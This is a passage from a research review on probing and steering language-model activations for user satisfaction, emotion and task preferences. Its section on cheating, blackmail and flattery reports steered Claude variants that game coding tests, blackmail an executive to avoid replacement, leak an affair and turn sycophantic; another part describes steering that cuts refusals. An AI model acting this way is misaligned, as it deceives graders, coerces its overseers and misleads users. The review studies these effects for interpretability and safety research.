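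The two methods pick up different things, but some of the difference may come from training. TRACE learned from ratings of thousands of pairs, while Gooding and Grefenstette improved the language model only by adjusting its prompt. The embeddings also come from the text, so a model that read the transcript better could in principle detect the same repetition and drift. But a chat model that receives no timestamps can't detect that the user waited too long, so no probe can recover this from its activations.

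The study also suggests baselines for a satisfaction probe. Users gave lower ratings to longer conversations and to ones in which the assistant repeated itself. A probe should predict satisfaction better than the number of turns and a measure of repetition do, just as a value probe should predict better than question length does.

### Reading satisfaction from Qwen3

The most direct attempt to read satisfaction from activations is BoRP (Bootstrapped Regression Probing), which Sun, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *BoRP*, developed at Alibaba to monitor a chat product. BoRP gives a Qwen3 model a finished conversation, a rubric and a request for a score from 1 to 5, then does the following:

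1. Add "5" as the model's answer and save the final layer's activations at that token.
2. Replace the "5" with "1" and save the activations again.
3. Subtract the second set from the first. This should cancel much of what the two have in common, such as the syntax of the conversation.
4. Add two numbers that describe the result: its length, and its distance from the average result.
5. Convert all of this into a score with partial least squares.

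Qwen3-14B has 5,120 activations per token, so the fifth step starts with 5,122 numbers, far more than the 700 conversations in the study's main dataset. Ordinary regression could fit almost any set of labels with that many inputs. Partial least squares first reduces the inputs to a few directions. If X holds the inputs for all conversations, y holds their satisfaction scores and w is a direction of length 1, the first direction is the one that maximises:

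cov(Xw, y) = sd(Xw) × corr(Xw, y) × sd(y)

The method then removes what that direction accounts for and finds another direction. BoRP keeps five directions and predicts the score from a weighted sum of the values along them.

Principal component analysis (PCA), the usual alternative, ranks directions only by how much the inputs vary along them. If a topic direction has a standard deviation of 10 and a correlation of 0.02 with satisfaction, and another direction has a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8, PCA ranks the topic direction first. Partial least squares ranks it second, because 10 × 0.02 is less than 1 × 0.8. But if the topic's correlation with satisfaction were 0.1, both methods would rank the topic direction first. A correlation of that size could easily arise in a product whose users are happier with recipes than with tax advice.

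Senior experts graded the 700 conversations, taken from production logs, for "user acceptance". Sun and colleagues measured agreement with the experts using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. The baselines were Qwen3 models that generated their scores as text.

| Method | Krippendorff's alpha | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|
| BoRP on Qwen3-14B | 0.796 | 0.806 |
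| BoRP on Qwen3-8B | 0.727 | 0.733 |
| Score written by Qwen3-Max | 0.733 | 0.739 |
| Score written by Qwen3-14B | 0.619 | 0.623 |

Scores read from Qwen3-14B's activations were much better than the scores the same model gave when asked for a number, and better than those from the far larger Qwen3-Max. Sun and colleagues conclude that the activations contain distinctions that are missing from the written scores, partly because smaller models rarely give extreme scores.

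That may be right, but BoRP also learned from expert labels, and the models that wrote out scores did not. Alpha penalises a judge who ranks conversations well but scores them all too high. This is why Qwen3-Max had an alpha of only 0.153 when Sun and colleagues had models rate how wordy replies were, even though its scores had a correlation of 0.622 with human scores. Shifting or stretching the written scores to fit the expert labels might therefore close part of the gap. It could not close all of it for Qwen3-14B, because the correlation would stay at 0.623.

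BoRP's results also depend heavily on how it is trained. Sun and colleagues gave extra weight to unusual conversations because most real ones get middling scores. Without this weighting, alpha fell to 0.615, about the same as for Qwen3-14B's written scores. Using PCA instead of partial least squares lowered alpha to 0.552.

The rubric limits what BoRP can detect. Sun and colleagues used activations to find extreme conversations without labels, then had a language model infer the rubric from them. Scores depend mostly on the user's visible reaction. A 5 requires explicit praise, such as "Awesome". A related follow-up question scores 4, pointing out an error scores 2, and an insult scores 1. A user who leaves happy without saying so doesn't score higher for it. A classifier that used only the words of the user's messages might do well on this task, but the comparison didn't include one.

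BoRP therefore shows that satisfaction expressed in a transcript can be decoded from a model's activations while the model is grading that transcript. It doesn't show that a chat model estimates satisfaction while writing a reply. The rubric, the request for a score and the added digits all push the activations towards a judgement that ordinary chat might never require. A probe for ordinary chat would have to work without these additions, on activations from before the user reacts.

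### A dashboard for the model's view of the user

Research on how chat models represent their users studies settings closer to ordinary conversation. Yida Chen and colleagues, including Viégas and Wattenberg, built the first working version of a chatbot dashboard that the two had proposed. Its gauges show the model's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. According to *From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry* (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2024), the team used GPT-4 to role-play users of known backgrounds, then fitted linear probes to activations in a chat model's middle layers. The probe for high or low socioeconomic status was 97% accurate.

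Chen and colleagues trained two probes for each attribute. For the *reading probe*, they added the start of a sentence in which the chatbot describes the user, such as "I think the age of this user is", and took the activations at its last token. For the *control probe*, they took the activations at the last token of the user's message, and they used this probe's direction to steer the chatbot. In one demonstration, a user in Boston asked how to get to Hawaii. The chatbot mentioned direct flights, but after the researchers steered its representation of the user towards low socioeconomic status, it said there were none.

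The reading probe has the same weakness as BoRP's request for a score, because the added sentence prompts the model to work out the attribute. The control probe is a better template for probing satisfaction because it uses the conversation unchanged.

Viégas and Wattenberg also describe a test of whether the socioeconomic probe tracks the user or just the user's words. The team compared "I have a Rolls-Royce car" with "George told me his friend has a Rolls-Royce car", and repeated the comparison for makes from Kia upwards. If the probe responded only to the name of the car, its output would rise just as much in both versions. They concluded that the output depended on facts about the user as well as on the words.

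Satisfaction is harder to probe than an attribute like education, because it can change with every reply, while a user's education rarely changes during a chat. A 2026 replication of the dashboard probes in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct added a probe for mood. The other probes clearly tracked attributes of the user, but the mood probe only partly separated the user's emotion from the general emotional tone of the conversation. Adding a single emoji to a message changed the mood probe's prediction in half the pairs tested. This is one researcher's result, but satisfaction probes may have the same problems, because satisfaction is more like mood than like age.

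### Whose emotion a feature follows

The emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5 have a similar problem, since they follow the current text and not any one person. In one of Sofroniew and colleagues' examples, a user writes that they feel great after taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous dose, and asks for help getting more. The "terrified" direction is more active during this cheerful message than during a version with a safe dose. Someone who took this as a measure of the user's feelings would wrongly conclude that the user was terrified.

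Sofroniew and colleagues then looked for a direction that consistently tracks one person's emotion. They generated dialogues in which a character has a known emotion but may hide it, discuss something neutral, write a story or talk about other people. A classifier used the activations during that character's turns to identify which of 15 emotions the character had. It was right 76% of the time for hidden emotions and 39% when the topic was neutral, compared with 6.7% by chance.

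The classifier had seemed to work, but its readings were very low when the researchers ran it on a large collection of ordinary documents, and the passages with the highest readings contained little recognisable emotion. The researchers suspect that it had learned quirks of the generated dialogues. A lasting emotional state could still exist in a form that a linear probe can't detect, or the model could rely on attention instead. A satisfaction probe trained on generated chats should also be tested on ordinary documents, because its accuracy on held-out chats from the same generator would not reveal this problem.

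The model represents the current speaker's emotions separately from the other speaker's, based on whose turn it is. Sofroniew and colleagues found nearly the same directions when they renamed the user and assistant "Person 1" and "Person 2", or presented the dialogue as a story told by the assistant. They found no direction specific to the user. The "other speaker" directions also seem to include how the current speaker might react, not only what the other speaker feels.

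*Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) found a similar arrangement for personality traits in Qwen3-32B. The researchers gave the model descriptions of eight characters, one after another, and trained probes to recover every character's trait at each point. The model represented the current character's trait and the previous character's trait along two nearly unrelated sets of directions (r = 0.11). The researchers found no separate set of directions for the user or the assistant when the two took turns describing characters or described themselves.

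The model also didn't use all the information that probes could decode. To answer whether anyone in the story was tall, it used the tokens describing the tall character, even though probes could also decode the trait from the next character's tokens. Similarly, a probe might decode the user's frustration from the assistant's tokens while the model relies on the user's message.

Models represent emotional tone even before chat training, so any feature that seems to represent user satisfaction may represent tone instead. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) derived directions for the same 171 emotions from an open base model. Their main axis correlated at 0.72 with people's ratings of pleasantness, slightly lower than in Claude. Much of the structure was already in the model's token embeddings, the fixed vectors that represent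 each token before the model uses any context. A probe can therefore partly predict "satisfaction" from vocabulary alone. Hollowell didn't repeat the experiments on speakers, so the evidence on speakers' emotions still comes from Claude.

### The same words from different speakers

To show that a feature represents the user's satisfaction, a researcher can keep the emotional words the same and change who says them. For example, the user can say "This is perfect, exactly what I asked for" or "This is useless, nothing like what I asked for" about the assistant's last reply. A character can say the same sentences in a story the user has pasted in for translation.

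The assistant's version needs more care, because if the assistant really lost its temper, the user would probably be annoyed too, and a true satisfaction feature would respond. Instead, the user could ask the assistant to play a customer in order to practise handling complaints, so that an angry line is as useful to the user as a pleased one.

In a fourth version, the user says the words about a plumber's quote. Only emotion about the assistant's help is evidence of satisfaction with the conversation. *Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh et al., 2026) made a similar distinction in Gemma-3-4B, using messages in which the user's emotion was directed at the model, concerned the user or concerned someone else.

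The table shows whether each kind of feature should give different readings for the pleased and angry sentences. The first four columns cover readings at the end of the sentence, and the last covers readings on a neutral reply that follows the user's comment about the assistant.

| What the feature tracks | User, about the reply | Assistant, playing a customer | Character in a pasted story | User, about a plumber | Neutral reply afterwards |
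|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's satisfaction | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| User's mood | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Current speaker's emotion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Other speaker's emotion | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Tone of nearby words | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The neutral reply has to be identical in both cases, perhaps "Noted. What is next on the list?" If the model wrote its own reply, it would probably apologise to the angry user, and the probe could detect the apology.

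A feature that tracks the current speaker's emotion and one that tracks the tone of nearby words give the same pattern, so telling them apart requires another test sentence. An amused user could repeat their sister's complaint: "My sister said, 'This is useless, nothing like what I asked for', and we both burst out laughing." The tone feature should fall during the complaint, while the emotion feature should recover as soon as the laughter shows how the user feels.

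Real features will rarely match a row exactly, so the sizes of the differences matter. Here are some invented readings, averaged over 50 pairs of sentences:

| Who says the words | Pleased | Angry | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| User, about the reply | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Assistant, playing a customer | 3.3 | 2.8 | 0.5 |
| Character in a pasted story | 5.1 | 4.5 | 0.6 |
| User, about a plumber | 2.0 | 1.3 | 0.7 |

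The angry character has a higher reading than the pleased user, which would confuse a researcher who compared the raw numbers. Stories can change activations for reasons unrelated to emotion. When Danilov and colleagues looked for features that distinguished ordinary replies, role-play and story writing, very few of the features they kept were active in both ordinary replies and stories. Comparing pleased with angry words within each row removes any constant shift of this kind.

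The feature's activation changes by 1.8 when the user is talking about the assistant's reply, and by up to 0.7 when the same words are unrelated to satisfaction with the reply. About 1.1 of the 1.8, or 61%, therefore seems specific to the user's satisfaction. The rest could reflect mood or tone, as with the mood probe in Llama.

All of these tests use satisfaction expressed in words. A harder test would compare conversations that the same user ended with the same polite phrase but privately rated differently. If the feature responded the same way to "Thanks for talking to me" after a useful chat as after the failed one about television, it would be tracking politeness.

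## Testing whether the feature influences behaviour

A probe could pass every test so far even if the model's replies don't depend on the feature the probe detects. Steering, ablation and swapping activations between conversations all test for that dependence.

### Adding, removing and swapping

Suppose a model's activation along a direction drops when the user is annoyed, and the model usually apologises to annoyed users. This correlation doesn't establish whether the drop causes the apology.

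*Steering* tests whether a change along the direction is enough to change the model's behaviour. For example, a researcher can lower the reading while the user is content. If the model starts apologising, the lower reading is enough to produce apologies. But the model may not rely on this direction in ordinary conversations, because an artificial change can trigger behaviour that normally has another cause.

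*Ablation* tests whether the direction is necessary by removing it while the model responds to an annoyed user. If the apologies stop, they depended on something that the ablation removed, though it may serve a more general purpose, like the value neurons that Qwen needed for maths. If the apologies continue, the model may carry the same information along other directions or retrieve it from the user's message through attention.

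*Activation patching* copies activations from one conversation into another at the same layer and position. The copied values are ones the model produced itself, so they are less likely to be unnaturally large. But a token's activations carry many properties at once, and a full swap doesn't show which of them mattered. To test one feature, the researcher can swap only the component along its direction u, a vector of length 1:

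h_new = h_B + ((h_A − h_B) · u) u

Here h_A comes from the conversation with the pleased user and h_B from the one with the annoyed user. If their readings are 2.4 and 0.6, the swap adds 1.8 to h_B along u and changes nothing else.

Venkatesh (2026), in *Negative Before Positive*, used full swaps on three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. Each test had three prompts, such as a user being accepted into a PhD programme, being rejected from it, or just receiving an email about it. Venkatesh ran the email prompt with activations from one of the other two, one layer at a time, and measured the change in this score:

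score = average log-probability of words like "congratulations" − average log-probability of words like "okay" and "sorry"

To check that the models responded to more than the topic, Venkatesh also compared the scores without any swapping. In 69% to 85% of cases, depending on the model, good news scored above the neutral prompt and bad news scored below it. Venkatesh gives 50% as the chance rate, but two independent coin flips would produce this pattern only 25% of the time, and a model that reacted only to the topic would almost never produce it. This makes the evidence against topic detection stronger than the paper suggests. But the score measures only how likely certain words are, so it can't show whether valence affects anything else the model does.

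### Doses and controls

Researchers usually give steering strength as a fraction of the typical length of the activations at that layer. If the typical length is 200, a strength of 0.05 adds a vector of length 10, which can be a large change along a single direction. Gemma-3-27B has 5,376 activations per token in each layer. A vector of length 200 spread evenly over that many dimensions would typically have a component of about 200 / √5376 = 2.7 along any one direction, so the added vector would be nearly four times as large. Real activations are not spread evenly, so it is better to record the feature's readings in ordinary conversations and keep the steered readings within that range.

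Steering too strongly also makes the text incoherent. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) used another language model to judge whether Gemma's steered replies were coherent. At most 4% were incoherent at strengths up to 0.05, but the share rose to 11% at 0.07 and 97% at 0.10. A steered model can lose ability even when its text stays coherent, so researchers should test it on a task such as maths as well.

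The usual control is to steer with a random direction of the same length. If this changes behaviour as much as steering with the feature does, the effect comes from disturbing the model in general. This test is easy to pass because a random direction has little to do with anything the model represents. A harder test uses a matched direction, which is another interpretable feature with a similar range of readings. For example, if steering towards formality produces as many apologies as steering towards annoyance, the apologies aren't specific to annoyance.

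Steering along the same direction can also make a model flag a problem that doesn't exist. Gilg and colleagues used long business prompts, some of which contained an ethical problem, such as an executive tipping off a friend about an unannounced acquisition. In other versions, a routine detail replaced the problem. The unsteered model never flagged these harmless versions, but steering negatively on the routine detail made it flag a problem 49% of the time, compared with 2% for steering on a neutral passage of similar length.

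### Steering Claude's preferences

Sofroniew and colleagues steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the 171 emotion vectors they had extracted from short stories. Claude had written 12 stories per emotion on each of 100 topics, with instructions not to use the emotion word or a direct synonym. The researchers left out the first 49 tokens of each story because the emotion might not be apparent yet. They also removed the main directions along which activations varied in emotionally neutral dialogues.

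They then offered Claude every pair of 64 activities in both orders and compared the probabilities of the answers "A" and "B". They used these 4,032 comparisons to give each activity an Elo rating. Separately, they asked how Claude would feel about each activity and measured how strongly each emotion vector was active on the words describing it. The Elo ratings had a correlation of 0.71 with the activity of the "blissful" vector and −0.74 with that of the "hostile" vector.

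To test for a causal effect, the researchers steered the model on the words of half the activities and left the other half unsteered. Steering with "blissful" raised the steered activities' ratings by an average of 212 points, and steering with "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the standard Elo scale, an activity evenly matched with another would have a 77% chance of being chosen after gaining 212 points and a 15% chance after losing 303.

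The comparison across 35 emotion vectors is more convincing than either figure alone. The better a vector's readings had predicted preference, the more steering with it changed preference (r = 0.85). All 35 were applied at the same strength, so they serve as matched controls for one another. That strength was high, though, at half the typical length of the activations. Steering could also have changed how Claude represented the activity rather than its preference for it. With the "blissful" vector added to its words, "format data into tables" might be represented as an unusually pleasant kind of formatting.

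### Cheating, blackmail and flattery

The same study used much weaker steering to test whether emotion vectors affect misbehaviour. In seven coding tasks, no honest solution could pass all the tests. One task was to write a function that adds up a list of numbers in no more than a fifth of the time Python's built-in function needed for the longest list. The numbers in each test list happened to rise in equal steps, so a formula could give the sum without adding them up. In one steered run, Claude wrote code that checked ten entries for equal steps and then applied the formula. The code passed the tests but would give wrong sums for many other lists.

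The blackmail scenario used an earlier version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 because the released version too often recognised that it was being tested. Claude played a company's email assistant that was about to be replaced, and learned that the executive in charge was having an affair.

| Behaviour and steering strength | Vector | Steered down | Unsteered | Steered up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating, all seven tasks (0.1) | Desperate | about 5% | – | about 70% |
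| Cheating, all seven tasks (0.1) | Calm | about 65% | – | about 10% |
| Cheating, list task (0.05) | Desperate | 0% | 30% | 100% |
| Cheating, list task (0.05) | Calm | 100% | 30% | 0% |
| Blackmail (0.05) | Desperate | 0% | 22% | 72% |
| Blackmail (0.05) | Calm | 66% | 22% | 0% |

Valence alone doesn't explain these results, since steering towards "happy" and towards "sad" both made blackmail less common. The results for anger show why researchers need to read the transcripts as well as count outcomes. Blackmail peaked at a steering strength of about 0.025 and then declined, but Claude wasn't behaving better. At 0.1, it angrily told the whole company about the affair, which left it nothing to threaten the executive with.

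Sofroniew and colleagues also measured the "desperate" vector during an unsteered attempt at the list task. Its activation rose as tests failed and fell when the shortcut passed. The function was still wrong for other lists, so a feature that tracked whether it was correct should not have signalled success. The vector may have tracked the test results, which a grader would score, or just the tone of Claude's comments, which included "Excellent! The solution works", but one transcript isn't enough to tell which.

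Steering towards "happy", "loving" or "calm" made Claude more sycophantic, while steering away from them made it less sycophantic but harsher. One user believed their paintings predicted disasters. Without steering, Claude politely suggested coincidence and proposed testing the idea with a dated painting. Steered towards "loving" at a strength of 0.1, it called the paintings "a profound gift", and at −0.1 it rejected the idea more bluntly than usual. A feature for warmth can therefore affect whether the model tells users what they want to hear, even if the model doesn't estimate how satisfied they will be.

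### What post-training changed

Sofroniew and colleagues measured the same vectors in the base model and the finished Claude Sonnet 4.5, at the colon just before the assistant's reply. The two models' measurements correlated at 0.83 on neutral prompts and 0.67 on emotionally challenging ones. Post-training increased activation for emotions like "brooding", "reflective" and "gloomy", and decreased it for "playful", "enthusiastic" and "spiteful". The changes on neutral prompts correlated at 0.90 with those on challenging prompts, so most of the effect seems to be a general shift in the assistant's tone.

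In one prompt, the user called the model "basically perfect". Training lowered the readings of the "happy" and "jubilant" vectors and raised those of "uneasy" and "troubled". The user was delighted, so the vectors were not simply tracking user satisfaction at that point. The trained model rejected the compliment and said that such praise made it a bit uncomfortable, which matches the new readings.

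This comparison covers all of Claude's training after pretraining, so it can't show that reward caused the shift. The researchers also looked at transcripts from reinforcement learning. Most high readings came from emotional text in the task, but "panicked" was also active when an interface broke or the data seemed contradictory. Such events could lower the expected reward, but they could just as easily make worried language appropriate.

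### Steering Gemma's choice of tasks

*Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* started from choices instead of emotion words. The author fitted utilities to Gemma-3-27B's choices between pairs of tasks, then trained a linear probe to predict those utilities from the model's activations on single tasks. On new tasks, the probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with the utilities. The probe also picked the preferred task in 77% of pairs, while noise in the utilities limited the achievable accuracy to about 87%.

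When the author left one topic out of training and tested on it, the correlation was still 0.82. A probe on the base model reached 0.63, and one using a small text-embedding model reached 0.35. A commenter objected that this embedding model was too weak to be a fair baseline. With a stronger embedding model, the baseline came close to the base model, so much of the base model's result may reflect the content of the tasks.

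The probe also tracked changes in preference caused by system prompts. When the author told Gemma that it loved or hated something, such as cheese, the probe's readings on related tasks changed along with Gemma's choices (r = 0.95). This still held for tasks that mixed two interests, such as a maths problem about cheese (r = 0.86). In another test, changing one sentence of a ten-sentence biography moved the matching task to the top of the probe's ranking of 50 tasks in 36 of 40 comparisons.

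The probe failed on a sadistic persona that preferred harmful requests. Its readings correlated with that persona's utilities at −0.16, compared with 0.73 and 0.74 for two milder personas. But a probe trained on a villain persona had a correlation of 0.68 for the sadist, so Gemma's activations contained information about the sadist's preferences that the original probe missed.

The steering test used 300 pairs of tasks in which Gemma chose each task at least 20% of the time. At a strength of 0.03, adding the probe's direction on the words of one task and subtracting it on the words of the other changed the probability of choosing a task by about 17 percentage points. Random directions changed it by −0.8 points on average.

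Gilg and colleagues' later full paper found a much larger effect than this first report. They trained a probe for layer 23 and steered at that layer, using 150 pairs that were not limited to close choices. The probability of choosing the favoured task rose from about 1% at a strength of −0.06 to 99% at +0.06. They picked the layer after trying many and widened the range of strengths after seeing results, so the exact figures may be optimistic, but selection alone can't explain an effect this large.

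The probe predicted preferences best at around layer 32, but steering worked mainly between layers 17 and 26. Researchers who steer where the probe is most accurate may therefore intervene too late in the network. This is a likely reason for the smaller effect in the first report, which used a probe from layer 31.

By contrast, ablating (removing) the preference direction left 98% to 99% of Gemma's choices unchanged, even at layer 23. So the direction can control Gemma's choices but isn't necessary for them, probably because other directions carry similar information. After the researchers removed the direction from the activations, new probes could still predict preferences on familiar topics, but they no longer worked across topics.

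Surprisingly, removing a *random* direction changed more choices, leaving only 75% to 96% the same. One possible reason is that a random direction puts some weight on the few very large activations that also complicated the value-neuron ablations, so removing it can disturb the other activations. The preference direction may largely avoid the very large ones. A random direction is therefore not always a harmless baseline for ablation.

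Gilg and colleagues used patching to locate where Gemma stores its choice between two tasks. They gave it the same two tasks in opposite orders, then copied the activations at the token that ends the user's message from one run into the other. This reversed the choice in 57% of 9,611 cases. In a smaller set where copying reversed the choice 84% of the time, replacing both tasks with unrelated ones lowered the rate to 31%. The copied activations therefore seem to contain information about both the position to choose and the task Gemma prefers.

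The method may not work on other models. On Qwen-3.5-122B, a probe predicted preferences better than on Gemma (r = 0.946), but steering along its direction moved the choice probability by only 0.06, compared with 0.94 on Gemma. The pilot used only ten pairs and steered one layer at a time, which may work poorly in a model that sends different tokens through different parts of the network.

### Telling an evaluation from a description

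A probe that predicts which tasks Gemma likes might only be detecting the type of task. Gemma likes maths, so a "this is maths" feature would predict many of its choices. Gilg and colleagues call a feature *evaluative* if it represents how favourable something is to the model in its current context. They test for this by keeping the task the same and changing the model's preference. The feature's reading should change with the preference if it is evaluative and stay the same if it is descriptive.

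The researchers paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics and supplied replies that fulfilled each request. With Gemma in its normal role, the probe scored the harmful versions 4.52 points lower. When a prompt gave Gemma the sadistic persona from the earlier report, the probe scored them 1.15 points higher. A probe trained on a separate text-embedding model still scored the harmful versions lower under the persona prompt, though the gap shrank from 3.23 to 1.01. The conversation's wording alone therefore doesn't easily explain the reversal.

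The reversal occurred only in Gemma and only at the end of the assistant's reply. In Gemma at the end of the user's message, and in Qwen at both positions, the gap between harmful and harmless requests shrank but did not change sign. The text-embedding probe also reversed in other tests, such as when a prompt told the model to lie. The evidence for an evaluative feature is good in that one Gemma setting but mixed overall.

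In Gemma, true statements also scored higher than false ones on the preference direction, by about 1.9 standard deviations, when the prompt gave no persona. When the prompt described the model as a compulsive liar, the difference reversed to −1.84, so the direction was not simply tracking truth. The test without a persona could not have distinguished it from a correctness feature.

The same approach could test a satisfaction feature. A user could share a poem and ask either for brutal criticism or for a few encouraging words to read before a performance, and receive the same harsh reply in both cases. A feature for the reply's tone should hardly change, whereas a satisfaction feature should be more active when the user wanted criticism. If steering the satisfaction feature down made the model stop and ask what the user had hoped for, that would be evidence that the feature affects the conversation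 as well as tracking it.

### Does steering just make certain words likelier?

A direction can affect a reply without the model using it to evaluate anything. In the last step, the model computes a score, or logit, for each possible token from its final activations. Leaving aside normalisation, if steering adds αv to those activations, the logit of a token with output vector w changes by:

Δ logit = α (v · w)

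If changing the feature raises the logit for "Sure" by 1 and lowers the logit for "Sorry" by 1, the odds of the model starting with "Sure" instead of "Sorry" rise by a factor of e², about 7.4. A model that starts with "Sure" will usually go on to help.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, found evidence for this explanation, which they call *lexical mediation*. They derived directions for 27 emotions in Llama-3.1-8B from 211,225 labelled texts, and used these to build axes for valence and arousal (how calm or excited an emotion is). Raising arousal made the model refuse less and agree with users more. On one set of harmful requests, refusals fell from 87% to 5% at the highest strength, while random directions changed refusal rates by no more than 2 or 3 percentage points.

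Words that begin refusals, such as "sorry" and "can't", have output vectors in the negative, low-arousal region, while words like "sure" and "here" are on the positive side. Steering therefore changes their probabilities as the formula predicts. At a moderate strength of 0.30, raising arousal lowered the log-odds of refusal words by 5.63 and the refusal rate from 86.5% to 59.5%. Lowering arousal by the same amount raised the log-odds by 5.20 and the refusal rate to 93.5%. Emotional phrases in the prompt had a similar effect without steering. All 15 negative phrases tested moved the activations towards negative valence and low arousal, and refusals increased.

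The geometry doesn't match the behaviour perfectly, though. The two groups of words differ more in average valence (0.023) than in average arousal (about 0.007), yet arousal controlled refusals more cleanly than valence did.

The researchers also froze the logits of 21 refusal and compliance words at what they describe as the words' unsteered values. Refusals fell from 86.5% to 26.0%, while freezing 21 random words had no effect. The researchers take this to confirm that the probabilities of these words help make the model refuse. But this test involved no steering, so the freeze should have changed nothing. It must have disrupted refusals in some other way.

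Their steering results suggest that arousal also affects refusals by a route other than these 21 words. Without the freeze, lowering arousal at a strength of 0.10 raised refusals from 86.5% to 90.0%. With the freeze, the same steering raised them from 26.0% to 44.0%. If the 21 words were the only route, steering should have had no effect once their logits were frozen. Steering may have acted through other words, or it may have changed the model's decision earlier. Sun, Yan and colleagues don't claim that word likelihood is the only mechanism.

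Steering probably didn't change Gemma's choices just by making particular answer words more likely. Gilg and colleagues steered on the words of the tasks, not on the tokens where Gemma wrote its answer, and tried each pair in both orders. If the direction simply made "Task A" more likely, Gemma would have favoured the first task whichever one they steered towards. Instead, its choice followed the steered task. The direction might still make a task more noticeable rather than more attractive, which they don't fully rule out. The Claude preference experiment also steered only on the activities, so a direct effect on the answer token can't explain that result either.

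For cheating and blackmail, it is harder to rule out that steering changes behaviour through the words it promotes, because Sofroniew and colleagues steered while Claude was writing. The "desperate" vector directly promotes words like "urgent" and "bankrupt". In the list task, steering away from "calm" produced emotional outbursts like "WAIT. WAIT WAIT WAIT.", but steering towards desperation led Claude to cheat in calm, methodical language. Cheating therefore doesn't require obviously emotional words, though small changes in ordinary words like "maybe" could still lead the reasoning towards a shortcut.

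A better version of the freezing test could settle this by running an unsteered copy of the model on the same text as the steered one. At each step, the researcher would replace the steered model's logits for the suspect words with those from the unsteered copy. At zero steering strength, this would change nothing. If steering still increased cheating, it could not be acting mainly through those words.

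### Checking more than one behaviour

If a feature represents how well things are going for the model, steering it should affect several kinds of behaviour consistently. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* project, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) developed measures that could help test this. They study *functional wellbeing*, which is how far a model behaves as though some experiences are good for it and others bad, without assuming that it is conscious. Fortune (2026) reports that the study covered 56 models.

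The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Research Roundup* lists three kinds of measure: which of two experiences the model prefers, how it reports feeling, and what it does afterwards, including whether it uses a tool to end the conversation. Models tried to end conversations that scored badly, and the measures agreed more closely in more capable models.

Giving a model the option to end a conversation is especially useful for testing whether a feature only affects the model's choice of words. Steering might make the model write cheerful words in both its replies and its self-reports, so agreement between the two is weak evidence of any further effect. Ending a conversation is an action, and the command for it has no obvious emotional tone. Researchers could steer a candidate feature down and check whether the model ends conversations more often.

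The project ran a related test by changing the input instead of the activations. It trained texts and images, called euphorics, using only the models' choices between options. The euphorics also improved the models' self-reports and made their replies more positive, which is some evidence that these measures share a cause. But one euphoric text describes warm sunlight, children's laughter and fresh bread, so its positive tone may have carried over into the replies. The same may be true of the image euphorics, which look like noise to people but which models described as kittens, hearts and smiling faces.

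The project's scores for different kinds of conversation also show that functional wellbeing is not the same as task success or user satisfaction:

| Conversation | Wellbeing score |
|---|---|
| Intellectual or creative work | +1.32 |
| Writing good news | +1.09 |
| Coding or debugging | +0.70 |
| Writing bad news | −0.12 |
| Doing tedious tasks | −0.33 |
| User in crisis | −1.34 |
| User attempting a jailbreak | −1.63 |

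A model can write good and bad news equally well, and both users may be satisfied, but the scores differ by 1.21. The valence of the text probably explains much of that gap. Models also scored higher when users thanked them, which could reflect the user's satisfaction, the success of the task or only the friendly words.

*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) argues that a history of rejection lowers a model's sense of how it is doing, and that this state, measured through four indicators, predicts safety-relevant actions. But rejection also adds negative text to the conversation, which could change the model's actions directly. Patching could help separate the effect of the state from the effect of the text. A researcher would copy only the candidate feature's component from a conversation with rejections into one without them, and check whether the model's actions change.

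## Testing whether the model represents what its grader rewards

Suppose a reward model gives extra points to any recipe that contains chocolate, and a user asks for a lasagne recipe. A feature for "going well" might be more active when the recipe is good or the user says thank you. A model that knows what its grader rewards could add chocolate even though the user would hate the result. Finding the feature doesn't show whether the model has this knowledge, because the feature reflects how the conversation has gone so far, while knowledge of the grader also covers replies the model hasn't written yet.

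### An early comparison with the true feedback

Luke Marks, Abdullah and colleagues made the most direct comparison in *Interpreting Learned Feedback Patterns in Large Language Models* (released in 2023, presented at NeurIPS in 2024). They trained small models on feedback that followed a known rule, then tried to recover the feedback from the models' activations.

In the main task, three models with 70 to 160 million parameters continued film reviews. The reward came from VADER, a list of words that people had rated from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive). The researchers added up the ratings of the words in a text, divided the sum by 5 and capped the result at ±10. A text containing "loved" (2.9), "great" (3.1) and "bad" (−2.5) would get a reward of 3.5 / 5 = 0.7.

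To build the probe, the researchers took activations from the five layers that training had changed most and passed them through sparse autoencoders. They compared sentences such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful". The distance between the activations for "great" and "okay" counted as positive feedback, and the distance between those for "awful" and "okay" as negative feedback. They trained a linear regression to predict these signed distances, which they rescaled and compared with the VADER ratings.

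| Model | Kendall's tau | p-value | Positive words with the right sign | Negative words with the right sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.042 | 0.26 | 81% | 92% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.093 | 0.014 | 82% | 91% |
| GPT-Neo-125m | 0.023 | 0.48 | 76% | 84% |

Kendall's tau is the share of word pairs that the probe ranks in the right order minus the share it ranks in the wrong order. A tau of 0.093 means that the probe ranked about 55% of pairs correctly, barely better than guessing. The probe seems much better at predicting signs, but that accuracy is hard to reconcile with such a low tau. On a list with equal numbers of positive and negative words, signs as accurate as Pythia-160m's should give a tau of about 0.36, even if the order within each group were random.

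The same study also reports accuracies of 99.8% to 100% on a simpler task, in which the probe only had to classify texts as earning positive or negative feedback. For this task, the researchers trained the three small models and Gemma-2b to be helpful and harmless, and trained other copies to be toxic. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model.

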